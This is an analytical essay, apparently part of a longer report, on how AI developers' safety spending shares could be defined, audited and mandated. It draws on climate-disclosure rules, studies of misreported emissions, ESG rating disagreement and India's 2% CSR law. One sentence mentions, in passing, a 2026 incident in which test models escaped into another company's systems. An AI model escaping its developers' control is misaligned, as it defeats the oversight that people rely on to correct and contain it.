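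The examples don't settle this either. The ISSB's *Accompanying Guidance on IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) gives two: the percentage of annual revenue that a company invests in research on lower-carbon products, and the percentage of its investment that goes to adaptation measures such as irrigation. Both are percentages, although the same table gives the unit as an amount of money. The first is still the closest measure in these standards to a safety share. Replacing "lower-carbon products" with "safety" would give safety research spending divided by revenue, which auditors already check.

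The metric also adds spending on risks to spending on opportunities, so an oil company's sea wall and its profitable battery factory can go into the same total. An AI version would combine a developer's spending on making its own models safe with its investment in security products it hopes to sell.

IFRS S2 is more helpful on costs that a company can't separate, though its rule covers the financial effects of climate risks, not capital deployment. A company that cannot isolate such an effect may omit the figure for it, but must explain why and describe the effect in words. It must also give a figure for the combined effect of the climate risk and the other factors, unless that figure would not be useful. Under a similar rule for mixed-purpose AI work, a company would publish the cost of the whole project and say that safety was one of the project's aims.

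The SEC chose a firmer rule in its suspended climate regulation of 2024. Companies would have reported, in a note to their accounts, certain costs from storms, floods and other severe weather once the total passed 1% of a benchmark such as pre-tax profit. If a cost had several causes, the company would have included the entire amount as long as the weather was a "significant contributing factor". A company that spent $10 million to rebuild a flooded warehouse and add new conveyor belts would have reported the full $10 million.

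Under the SEC's test, accountants don't have to divide an expense between weather and other causes, but the resulting totals overstate what the weather cost. That may be acceptable for damage, which companies have little desire to exaggerate. But they may want to exaggerate safety spending, and under this test they could count the full cost of a very large training run that had only a modest safety aim.

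### One AI project under the different rules

Suppose a developer spends $10 million training an AI agent that writes and runs software. A purely commercial version would have cost $7 million. The other $3 million, which the developer spends only for safety, pays for extra training and human review so that the agent asks permission before it deletes files or spends money.

| Rule | Question | Amount counted as safety |
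|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | What would the developer not have spent without the safety aim? | $3 million |
| Main purpose | Was safety the main reason for the project? | $0 |
| SEC's test | Was safety a significant contributing factor? | $10 million, if $3 million in $10 million is "significant" |
| Taxonomy's approach | Does the project meet published criteria? | $10 million or $0 |

If the project is part of a $100 million research budget that also includes $6 million of plain safety work, the safety share is 6% under the main-purpose rule, 9% under the incremental-cost rule and 16% under the SEC's test. Anthropic's strict method also gives 6%, and would still give 6% if safety accounted for $9 million of the project's $10 million, whereas the main-purpose rule would not. The choice of rule matters even more where the law sets a minimum, as India's 2% rule for social spending does.

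Most readers want to know how much the developer gave up for safety, and the incremental-cost rule answers that best. But it depends on the $7 million estimate for a commercial version that nobody trained. If one engineer thinks that version would have cost $5 million and another thinks $8 million, the safety figure could be anywhere from $2 million to $5 million, and an auditor has no invoice to check either estimate against. The best evidence would be a budget from before the developer added the safety features. Compute logs would help if the extra training ran as a separate job, like the dust collector in the Census Bureau's example, but not if the safety work consisted of changing the reward throughout a single training run.

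The main-purpose rule is easier to audit because it requires one yes-or-no judgment per project, and the document that approved the spending often contains evidence of that judgment. An auditor can read the document, check its date, and question the people who signed it. The PACE visits support this, since plants could most readily identify the costs of capital projects that had a purpose code in the accounts.

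The weakness of the main-purpose rule is that it counts either all of a project or none of it. Rewriting one sentence of an approval memo can change the counted amount from zero to $10 million, whereas a $1 million error in the baseline changes the incremental figure by only $1 million. Because the developer writes the memo, it could bundle $5.1 million of safety work with $4.9 million of product work and count all $10 million, or split our example in two and count a $3 million safety project. Splitting is more honest, and it makes the two rules agree when the parts are separate. A rule about project size, such as one entry per training job, would make bundling harder.

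These problems suggest using the main-purpose rule for the headline figure and listing mixed-purpose projects separately, with their full cost and the developer's estimate of the incremental part. In the example, the developer would report $6 million of safety work and separately list a $10 million mixed project with an estimated $3 million for safety. An auditor could check the first two numbers against records and would only have to judge whether the third was reasonable. The developer should write down the purpose and the baseline when it approves the project, because a year later its staff may have as much trouble remembering them as the manufacturer had remembering why it bought the spray guns.

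## Studies comparing company reports with outside facts

The engineer and the economist who toured factories for the PACE survey could look at the equipment behind the figures. Researchers rarely get that kind of access, so most compare a company's report with a record the company doesn't control, such as news coverage, air monitor readings or an emissions database. The quality of that outside record limits what the comparison can show, and for AI safety spending most of the record doesn't exist.

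### Missing events in top-graded reports

Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra?*, examined 23 reports for 2007 by energy and mining companies that had declared GRI's top levels, A or A+. Five researchers searched news sites, databases and documents from campaign groups and environmental agencies for damaging events from that year, such as spills, lawsuits and conflicts with local residents. An event counted only if it fell under a GRI indicator and appeared in at least two independent sources. They found 116 events, and Boiral looked for each one in about 2,700 pages of company reports.

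The companies described 10% of the events clearly, left out 54%, and mentioned the other 36% or so in terms too vague or slanted for a reader to recognise the problem. The German power company RWE, for example, was under investigation by the European Commission for shutting competitors out of a regional gas market. Its report stressed its commitment to fair access and mentioned only that the Commission was "demanding" independent operators for the networks. Shell left out the most events, including a French case about price-fixing on kerosene. More than 700 photographs in the reports showed unspoiled nature or happy people, mostly children, and ten clearly showed pollution.

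Boiral's figure of 90% for unreported events combines events the companies left out with events they mentioned only vaguely. The 54% left out entirely is a more reliable figure, because anyone can check whether an event is missing, while telling a clear account from a slanted one takes judgement. Some of the events were only allegations, such as discrimination claims against Shell, which Boiral counted whether or not they were justified. The sample of 23 reports, from two heavily criticised industries in one year, is also too narrow to give a rate for companies in general. Still, most of these reports had passed outside assurance, which evidently didn't prevent large omissions.

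Some false claims can be found without any outside record. Baker, in *That companies are making false sustainability claims isn't the scandal*, describes research at Vienna University that compared the GRI indicators companies said they had covered with what they had printed. For the main workforce indicators, 86% of companies said they had reported, but 11% met the full requirements. Anyone could run the same check on the Hiroshima forms, but it wouldn't work for safety resources, because the forms set no requirements for ticking "Safety".

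Boiral's method would work for AI incidents. A researcher could list the serious ones of 2026, including the escape of OpenAI's test models into Hugging Face's systems, and check whether the developers' formal reports mention each one. Spending is harder to cover this way because an underfunded safety team isn't a news event. OpenAI's shortfall on its 20% pledge made the news only because insiders talked to a reporter.

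### Air monitors and first digits

Many American factories must tell the EPA each year how many pounds of certain chemicals they release, and the agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and Self-Reported Data*, note that reported emissions fell by 48% during the 1990s. The EPA seldom checked these figures. In the year they cite, fewer than 2% of its compliance cases involved the inventory, and those often concerned factories that had filed no report.

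De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, tested whether falls in factories' reported emissions matched falls in measured air pollution. For 12 pollutants, they compared readings from more than 5,000 EPA monitoring stations with the reports of factories within 50 kilometres. The measured falls were not always as large as the reported ones.

A mismatch between a factory's reported emissions cuts and nearby air monitor readings is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove misreporting. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, so a factory could halve its emissions and barely change the reading.

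So de Marchi and Hamilton added a test that looks at the numbers themselves. In many large sets of figures that range from tens to millions, the first digit is d with a probability of

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under this pattern, called Benford's law, about 30% of the figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady rate has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends far longer with 1 as its first digit. People who make numbers up tend to spread the first digits too evenly.

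De Marchi and Hamilton expected the digits in company reports to follow Benford's law wherever the monitor readings did, but those for lead and nitric acid did not. According to Long and colleagues, these two chemicals were considered the most dangerous on the list, so the figures looked least reliable where factories had the most reason to understate them. Odd digits can also come from lazy estimates, however, such as a plant that writes "500 pounds" every year. The digits across the whole inventory do seem to follow Benford's law, and Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the lead figures became more accurate over time, which they called a puzzle.

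A digit test based on Benford's law needs hundreds of figures, so it can't be used on a developer that publishes only one safety share a year. The job-by-job database that Dean and Larsen propose would contain thousands of entries in chip-hours, and the test might expose invented ones. It would miss capabilities jobs relabelled as safety work, which is the likelier trick, because their chip-hours would be real.

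### Which companies disclose selectively

A company can also mislead by publishing accurate figures on its minor impacts and none on its major ones. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, summarise their attempt to measure this across thousands of companies. An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, sets out the method, which they applied to 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. Their score is

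selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of total damage those indicators cover

The draft gives the example of a railroad with 27 relevant pollutants that publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 cause 51% of its environmental damage, its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that published only its few worst pollutants would have a negative score, and a company that published either everything or nothing would score zero.

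Companies that did more environmental damage had lower scores. A company whose damage was one standard deviation worse than average scored about 0.10 lower, nearly half a standard deviation of the score. Marquis and colleagues argue that regulators and campaigners watch heavy polluters closely, which makes selective disclosure riskier for them. In support, they found that the effect was larger in countries with more environmental groups and stronger civil liberties, although those national features made no detectable difference to companies on average. Companies listed on a foreign exchange also scored lower, which the researchers attribute to contact with stricter norms of openness.

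Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts much the same, since companies that everyone expects to do badly gain most from full disclosure. There are two reasons for caution, though. First, the damage figures are not based on measured emissions. Trucost, a research company, estimated what each company would normally emit, largely from its revenue in 464 industries. Second, the same estimates determine how damaging a company looks and how selective it looks. Suppose greenhouse gases make up most of a steelmaker's damage and nearly every large company publishes its greenhouse gases. Steelmakers would then get low selectivity scores without being any more candid than others.

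The draft's averages fit that suspicion. It reports that companies without a foreign listing disclosed selectively "nearly twice as much" as those with one, but their average scores were −0.051 and −0.106. Both are below zero, so the typical company in either group disclosed a larger share of its damage than of its indicators. Although the study is good evidence about which companies are more selective than others, it is poor evidence that most companies disclose selectively.

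Clarkson, Li, Richardson and Vasvari (2008) studied 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries and found that those with better environmental performance published more voluntary environmental information. The theory of unravelling predicts this, because good performers want to stand out. The finding seems to conflict with that of Marquis and co-authors, but both can be true. Clarkson and co-authors measured how much companies disclosed, while Marquis and co-authors measured whether the disclosures covered what mattered, so a clean company could publish a great deal and still leave out its worst pollutant. Clarkson and co-authors also judged performance by data from the Toxics Release Inventory, so if dirty factories under-reported their releases, some companies may have been wrongly counted as good performers.

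The finding on scrutiny suggests that the best-known AI developers may not publish the most misleading safety figures. A smaller developer that few journalists follow would risk less by publishing only its favorable numbers.

### Vague language in climate reports

Reading thousands of reports by hand takes years, so researchers have trained language models to do it. Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained one called ClimateBERT on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences and used it to sort climate statements under the TCFD's four headings. They ran it on the annual reports of more than 800 companies that had publicly backed the TCFD's recommendations.

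Between 2017 and 2020, these companies' disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points. The TCFD had estimated an increase of 6.0 points, but it used a yes-or-no count and included companies that had not signed up. Most of the new material concerned governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote little about strategy, metrics or targets, the information investors need most. The journal version, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), concludes that companies' support for the TCFD was "mostly cheap talk", meaning statements a company can make without giving anything up or committing to anything.

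Those results are good evidence of cherry-picking. They are weaker evidence of "cheap talk", because the researchers compared reports only with earlier reports. A company could have written vaguely about the climate while cutting its emissions sharply.

In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues scored 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by the share of their climate commitments that were vague. A report with ten commitments, six of them vague, would score 0.6. They then compared the scores with outside data on emissions and with news reports of environmental incidents.

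Over the whole period, the score had no clear relation to emissions. But from 2017 to 2020, total emissions grew faster at companies with vaguer commitments. That total includes Scope 3 emissions by suppliers and customers, which are the hardest to measure. For Scopes 1 and 2, the emissions closest to a company's control, the researchers found a link in only one of the two versions of the analysis. Companies with more negative news coverage tended to make vaguer commitments, and those with vaguer commitments tended to get more negative coverage the following year, so it isn't clear from the data which came first.

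TCFD supporters scored about 0.035 higher than other companies, meaning they were slightly vaguer. Companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a campaign in which large investors press heavy emitters for specific plans, scored lower. Pressure from shareholders apparently did more to reduce vagueness than signing up to a set of principles. But companies chose whether to sign, and investors chose their targets, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

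In *Detecting Greenwashing*, Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 works and found that nobody had assembled a dataset of verified greenwashing cases. Most researchers test for a proxy, such as vagueness or an upbeat tone, without knowing how often it accompanies deception. Even people disagree about which commitments are specific. In *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks*, Ong, Mao and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,723 actions in Singaporean companies' sustainability reports and judged about a third too vague to classify as done or planned. The best system they tried scored below 48 out of 100 on unfamiliar topics. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better, but researchers would still lack verified greenwashing cases to test them against.

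Specific wording doesn't guarantee a clear commitment either. Software that looks for percentages and dates would have counted OpenAI's Superalignment pledge as specific, even though the pledge was loosely defined.

### Why ESG ratings disagree

Investors who don't have time to read the reports often buy ratings from agencies that score companies' ESG conduct. The agencies disagree a lot. A 2019 MIT Sloan working paper found an average correlation of 0.61 between the ratings of five agencies, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The published version, *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), added a sixth agency, and the average fell to about 0.54. This means one agency's rating accounts for about 29% of the variation in another's. By comparison, credit ratings from the largest agencies correlate at about 0.99.

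Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories and split the disagreement into three parts. Scope disagreement arises because one agency counts a category that another ignores, measurement disagreement because agencies score the same category differently, and weights disagreement because they give it different importance.

Here is a simplified version of the calculation, with two invented raters assessing an AI developer. Scores are points above or below the average developer. Each rater multiplies the scores by its weights and adds the results.

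| Category | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | +20 | 0.5 | −10 | 0.3 |
| Outside testing | +10 | 0.5 | +10 | 0.3 |
| Lobbying | not counted | – | −20 | 0.4 |
| Overall rating | +15 | | −8 | |

The two raters' overall ratings differ by 23 points. Only Rater B counts lobbying, which lowers its rating by 8 points, so scope accounts for 8 points of the difference. Their scores for safety research differ by 30 points, and they give it an average weight of 0.4, so measurement accounts for another 12. The remaining 3 points come from differences in the weights they use.

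Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between rating agencies, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. Agreeing on weights would therefore probably reduce the disagreement only slightly, though arguments about ratings are often about weights, such as whether carbon should matter more than labour rights. The agencies would still disagree about how well a company treats its workers if, for example, one counted lawsuits and another counted staff turnover.

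Part of the measurement gap came from what the researchers call a rater effect, in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher on individual categories too. Graders of AI developers could easily do the same, for example by scoring a developer with a cautious reputation generously where it has published nothing. The usual remedy is to hide the names, but there are so few frontier developers that an expert would recognise most of them from their answers.

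Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making all raters use the same method because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could learn to manipulate. In a later summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) prefers to standardise what companies disclose and leave the interpretation open. Berg also expects raters to keep disagreeing. Credit raters predict whether a borrower will repay and eventually find out, but no single measurable outcome shows which ESG rating was right.

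Raters of AI developers are in a similar position. A panel such as the Future of Life Institute's can grade consistently and still differ greatly from another competent panel, so one panel's grade is weak evidence on its own. If developers published the components of their safety shares under fixed definitions, raters would at least start from the same numbers, and readers could see why they disagreed, which they can't learn from a single grade.

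### What large companies write about AI risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) made the broadest AI comparison so far in *Unmitigated?*. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, and collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked each passage that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification. The researchers also emailed the companies for corrections, and 16 replied.

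Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

Saeri and colleagues compared company reports with the judgements of 272 experts on how severe each risk was, which industries were vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it. Companies in vulnerable industries were more likely to mention a risk, though most still didn't. Being judged responsible for a risk made no difference to whether companies mentioned it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Much safety research is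 about misalignment, so most of these developers had not publicly acknowledged the problem that a safety budget is largely meant to solve.

An expert's forecast is a weaker check than an air monitor's reading, because the forecast may be wrong. The study also counted even a single sentence recognising a risk, whether or not the company described any response, so the figures don't measure how much the companies do. The sample contains only companies publicly listed in December 2025, which leaves out several developers of the most capable models.

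Researchers could still use the experts' ratings as Trucost's damage estimates were used, to weight each risk and calculate a selective disclosure score for an AI developer. A developer that wrote at length about bias and privacy but never mentioned misalignment would have covered little of the expected harm, even though it discussed many topics.

### Outside records for safety spending

To test a developer's reported safety share the way de Marchi and Hamilton tested reported toxic releases, a researcher would need a record of the same quantity from someone other than the developer. Such records exist, or could exist, for some parts of the safety share.

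| Quantity | Possible outside record | What the record would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Cloud companies' bills; data centres' electricity use | The purpose of each job |
| Total R&D expense | Audited accounts, once a developer sells shares to the public | The amount spent on safety |
| Grants to outside researchers | The recipients' own accounts | All work inside the company |
| Size of the safety team | Staff profiles, job adverts, names on published research | Part-time and unpublished work, and work by AI agents |
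| Compute used for safety research | None | |

The records are most useful for checking the denominator. Cloud companies' bills would show rented compute that a developer had left out of its total, but the bills are private, so a regulator would probably have to ask for them. Electricity use is easier to observe from outside but is a much rougher measure, because chips differ in efficiency and the same building may serve both customers and researchers.

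Grants are the only part of the numerator that another organization would normally record too, because the recipient enters the money in its own accounts. A researcher could add up the grants that universities and non-profits report receiving and compare the total with what the developer reports giving.

No instrument outside the company can measure its internal safety research. A meter can show that a cluster of chips ran at full power for a week, but not whether the chips were testing a model for deception or making it better at sales, because both use the same electricity. Evidence of the purpose exists only in the developer's job logs and approval memos and in the memories of its staff. Former employees can supply some of it, though usually late and without documents. Otherwise, outsiders need the developer's permission to go inside and read the logs, as METR did for research speed.

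## Natural experiments on compulsory disclosure and spending

Comparing a company's report with outside facts can show whether the report is accurate, but not whether the duty to report changed the company's conduct. A company that volunteers a figure may have been planning to improve anyway. Researchers can better judge the effect of mandatory reporting when a new law covers some companies but not similar ones.

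The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an outcome in the group the law covers (the treated group) with the change in a similar group it doesn't cover (the comparison group). The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the law, assuming both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. For example, if injuries fell by 10% at covered mines and by 4% at other mines, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 percentage points.

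### Mine safety records in financial filings

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mostly a banking law, requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include injuries and safety citations in their quarterly and annual filings. They must also file a separate notice whenever a mine receives an "imminent danger order" for a particularly serious breach. The safety records were already public, because mine operators had to send them to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which posted them on its website.

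Hans Christensen of the University of Chicago and three co-authors (2017) compared mines belonging to these owners with mines whose owners the law did not cover. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* notes that the study covered 151 registered owners and counted citations per hour of inspection, which is sensible because inspectors who spend longer at a mine usually find more faults.

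The two safety results support each other because operators report the injuries, and could hide some, while government inspectors write the citations. The drop in productivity also suggests a real change, since a crew that takes more care will probably produce less per hour.

The researchers think that repeating public safety information in SEC filings made mines safer because investors read those filings and hardly ever look at a mine regulator's website. When an imminent danger order appeared in a filing as well as on the website, mutual funds cut their holdings in the company by more than twice as much as when it appeared on the website alone. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Funds that specialise in socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. Another plausible reason for the improvement is that senior executives have to sign the annual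 report, so the people who set a mine's budget now see its safety record.

The main doubt about the comparison is its timing. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey was a listed company, and other listed owners may have tightened their procedures after the disaster even without a disclosure law.

The study also can't show what happened to mining as a whole. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (2022), Christensen himself warns that registered companies will probably become less likely to operate the more dangerous mines and leave them to private or foreign owners that don't file with the SEC. He sees little evidence that those owners treat workers any better, so a listed company could improve its own record by selling its worst mine without making the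 miners any safer.

### Greenhouse-gas reporting in Britain and the United States

Since autumn 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to publish their total greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

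Much of this information was public too. A register for the EU's carbon market already showed the emissions of each large industrial site, but readers had to work out which company owned which sites and add up the figures. More than two thirds of the treated companies had also voluntarily given figures to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects such data from companies worldwide. So in Britain, as with the mines, putting known facts where investors would see them seems to have changed how companies behaved.

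This study measures emissions unusually well because accredited verifiers checked each site's figures in the register the same way before and after the new rule. But the study has only 24 treated companies, all from one country, so another British event in 2013 could explain part of the result. The same regulations also introduced other reporting duties, on subjects such as diversity and human rights.

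The effect also lasted only about two years. The British companies' emissions dropped as soon as the rule took effect, but the gap between the two groups later closed. Either the British companies' emissions rose again, which would mean the rule produced a temporary cut, or the other companies caught up, in which case the rule may have brought forward cuts that companies would have made anyway.

Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, studied a US programme that gave the public largely new information. Since 2010, thousands of factories and other industrial sites, mostly those emitting at least 25,000 tonnes a year, have had to measure their emissions and report them to the EPA, which first published the figures in January 2012. Tomar compared these sites with Canadian ones because Canada has close economic ties to the United States and had been publishing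 such data since 2004. After publication, emissions at the US sites fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian sites.

The two-year delay let Tomar separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. He found no significant fall in emissions when sites began measuring them and reporting only to the EPA. This is weaker evidence than the main result because he had to estimate what the sites had emitted before 2010. If the finding is right, requiring an AI developer to keep a database of its computing jobs would make its safety share checkable but might not change how it uses its compute.

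Tomar thinks managers used the published figures to compare their sites with their competitors'. The spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20% to 31%, and sites that the data showed were unusually carbon-intensive for their industry later made larger cuts. The effect was larger in states whose senators favoured climate action, which suggests companies worried about future laws. Unlike the mine study, Tomar's study found no strong sign of pressure from investors.

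The American figures are less trustworthy than the European ones because sites certify their own reports. The EPA runs electronic checks and can fine a company up to $37,500 a day for a violation, but when Tomar wrote, it had never taken enforcement action under the programme. Part of the 7.9% reduction could therefore reflect less honest reporting, especially since publication gave companies a new reason to understate their emissions. However, companies with US sites also increased their capital spending relative to those with Canadian ones, which fits real improvements better than misreporting.

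### Emissions that moved out of sight

Companies can also cut what they report by moving emissions to places the rule doesn't cover. Tomar left out power plants, but Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied them under the same US programme in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. Their method relies on differences in what plants had to disclose, as Muller explains in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (Niskanen Center, 2024). Plants that had to report cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7%, and the effect was stronger at plants owned by listed companies.

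Yang and colleagues found that owners with both reporting and exempt plants shifted emissions from the reporting plants to the exempt ones. According to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), emissions at some small exempt plants rose by at least 25%.

The exempt plants are small, so their larger percentage rise can add far fewer tonnes than the 7% cut saves. Suppose a large plant emits 1 million tonnes a year and a small one emits 20,000. A 7% cut at the large plant saves 70,000 tonnes and a 25% rise at the small one adds 5,000, so an owner would need fourteen such small plants to cancel the saving.

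Shifting can also distort the estimate. If an owner moves 5% of a reporting plant's emissions to an exempt plant of the same size, emissions fall by 5% at the reporting plant and rise by 5% at the exempt one. If the exempt plant is in the comparison group, difference-in-differences would show a cut of 10 percentage points, even though total emissions hadn't changed.

The evidence from other industries is more reassuring, though incomplete. Tomar found the largest cuts in industries that can't easily move, such as cement and glass. Offshoring would produce the opposite pattern. A power company can shift output between plants in an afternoon, but a cement works has to stay near its limestone. Downar and colleagues had no data on sites outside Europe, so they could not rule out that companies moved emissions there. They also measured only direct emissions, so a factory that closed its own generator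 and bought electricity would have shown a cut even if its supplier then burned more gas.

AI developers could move compute more easily than any of these companies could move production. A developer that reports safety as a share of its total investment would be tempted to move capabilities work outside the reporting boundary, which would raise the share.

### India's 2% rule

India went beyond disclosure and set a spending target. Section 135 of its Companies Act of 2013 covers any company with net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time), or with sales or net worth above much higher thresholds. These companies must spend at least 2% of their average profit over the last three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning causes such as education, health and the environment, or explain why they did not. They must also set up a board committee to oversee the spending.

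Dharmapala and Khanna (2016; journal version 2018) used accounts from nearly 4,000 companies in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*. After the rule took effect in the 2015 financial year, the probability that a covered company reported any CSR spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to companies below the thresholds. However, few companies had previously been required to disclose this spending, and the researchers counted missing figures as zero, so some companies that appeared to start spending may only have started reporting what they already spent.

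The largest 100 companies don't have this problem, because India's securities regulator made them disclose their CSR spending a year before the rule applied. Dharmapala and Khanna found usable figures for 55 of them.

| CSR spending in 2014 | Companies | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total spending, 2014 | Total spending, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% of profit | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
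| 2% of profit or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Companies below the line increased their spending by 8.5 billion rupees, while the ten companies at or above it cut theirs by 3.4 billion, offsetting two fifths of the increase. Total spending still rose by about a sixth.

These figures compare spending before and after the rule without a comparison group, since the rule covered every large company. Even without a law, unusually high spenders tend to fall back towards the average and low spenders tend to rise. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this by looking at companies that had spent between 1% and 2%. The typical company had spent about 1%, so this tendency alone should have led these companies to cut back. Instead, they raised their spending by about 0.4 percentage points. In 2015 a large cluster of companies also appeared at almost exactly 2%, which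 the same tendency would not produce. The evidence that the rule moved companies towards 2% is therefore fairly good, although the evidence that the highest spenders cut back comes from ten companies and one year.

One possible reason for that fall is that generosity no longer stood out. In Dharmapala and Khanna's example, a good company spends 4% to distinguish itself from companies that spend nothing. Once everyone spends 2%, it might need to spend 8% to stand out as much, and may decide the reputation isn't worth the money. Another possible reason is that people treat a number in a law as the normal amount. After the US Congress limited the tax deduction for an executive's salary to $1 million in 1993, some companies that had been paying their chief executives less raised their pay to $1 million.

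### Relabelling and substitution

Dharmapala and Khanna also found that covered companies became less likely to advertise at all, though this result doesn't show how much their advertising spending changed. Among smaller companies, the estimated fall was about the same size but not statistically significant.

This pattern of lower advertising and higher CSR spending in company accounts could reflect either relabelling or substitution. With relabelling, a company that sponsors a school sports day might move the expense from its advertising account to its CSR account, and the school gains nothing. With substitution, the company might cancel a billboard campaign and pay for a new classroom instead, because both win goodwill.

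When the plan first became public in August 2010, as a strict requirement without the option to explain, companies just above the profit threshold lost about 3% of their market value relative to those just below it. The loss was concentrated among companies with no reported advertising. Investors apparently expected advertisers to offset the cost somehow, which is consistent with either explanation.

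Relabelling can't account for everything. Companies with no advertising budget had no advertising spending to relabel, and investors would not have marked down their shares so far if they had expected the rule to change only the bookkeeping. Dharmapala and Khanna also found a similar result for CSR spending when they added charitable donations to their measure, so companies were not just moving old donations under a new heading. The rules exclude spending in the normal course of business, which should discourage the crudest relabelling if the exclusion is enforced. The rule most likely produced some new spending, some substitution and an unknown amount of relabelling. Invoices would settle how much was relabelled, because they would show whether a company was paying the same agency for the same event as the year before.

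### The case for and against a minimum safety share

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is a share of compute, not of a budget, so it can't show how far Anthropic is from that target. But a developer that devoted 6% of both its compute and its AI R&D budget to safety would have to raise the budget share more than fivefold to meet the target.

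India's experience gives the idea some support. Total spending rose even though the rule was lenient. Among the largest companies, only about a third reached 2%, and nearly all the rest explained why they had not. A company that did neither faced a fine of 10,000 rupees plus 1,000 rupees a day, or less than $6,000 for a full year. Each responsible officer faced the same penalty.

A developer that moves compute from capabilities to safety on its own may fall behind its rivals, a problem that Indian charity budgets don't have. A minimum would help, because if all developers have to move the same share, none loses as much ground. Gan's finding that committing to a fixed share has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability, further supports a minimum.

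The first objection concerns the definition of safety work. On the strictest count, the hypothetical developer in the first section's table has a safety share of 6%, so it would have to move about 27 of its 100 units of R&D compute out of capabilities to reach one third. On the broadest count, its share is already 26%, and it needs only about 8 more units, which it could relabel as safety by rewriting a few approval memos. Indian companies had a similar opportunity to relabel advertising, but AI developers have a much larger one because of mixed-purpose work.

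The level of the minimum also matters. A 5% minimum would be just below Anthropic's figure and could lead the company to lower it, as the 2% minimum seems to have led India's most generous companies to do. With a minimum of one third, few developers, if any, would be above it and able to cut their safety spending, but all of them would be under heavy pressure to relabel other spending as safety.

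A developer that raised its safety spending fivefold in a year might also waste much of it. Many Indian companies said they fell short because they hadn't had time to find worthy causes, and some promised to make up the difference later. Safety research needs trained people and good questions as well as money. A minimum set in compute would add Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, because it would favour the projects that use the most compute. A target set in money would do less damage if it rose over several years and let developers carry a shortfall forward.

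Spending mandates also affect companies differently. *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* found that India's mandate lowered the value of companies overall, but that consumer-goods companies that had already spent voluntarily on CSR benefited, while industrial companies and those with heavy capital spending lost. It concludes that a single rule doesn't suit every company. Similarly, an AI developer that trains the most capable models and one that mostly adapts older ones don't need to spend the same share on safety.

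A spending minimum would probably raise real safety spending somewhat and reported safety spending a good deal more. The case for a minimum is much weaker while developers can choose their own definitions, because a regulator couldn't tell real increases from reclassified spending. If developers first had to publish the components of their safety spending, with mixed-purpose work listed separately, regulators could at least see how much of a later rise came from reclassified projects.

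### Why results on outcomes may not carry over

Requiring AI developers to report their safety share may not improve safety the way compulsory injury figures did in the mine study, because a developer can honestly raise its share without making its models any safer. A mine operator can honestly lower its injury figure only by reducing injuries, which is the intended result.

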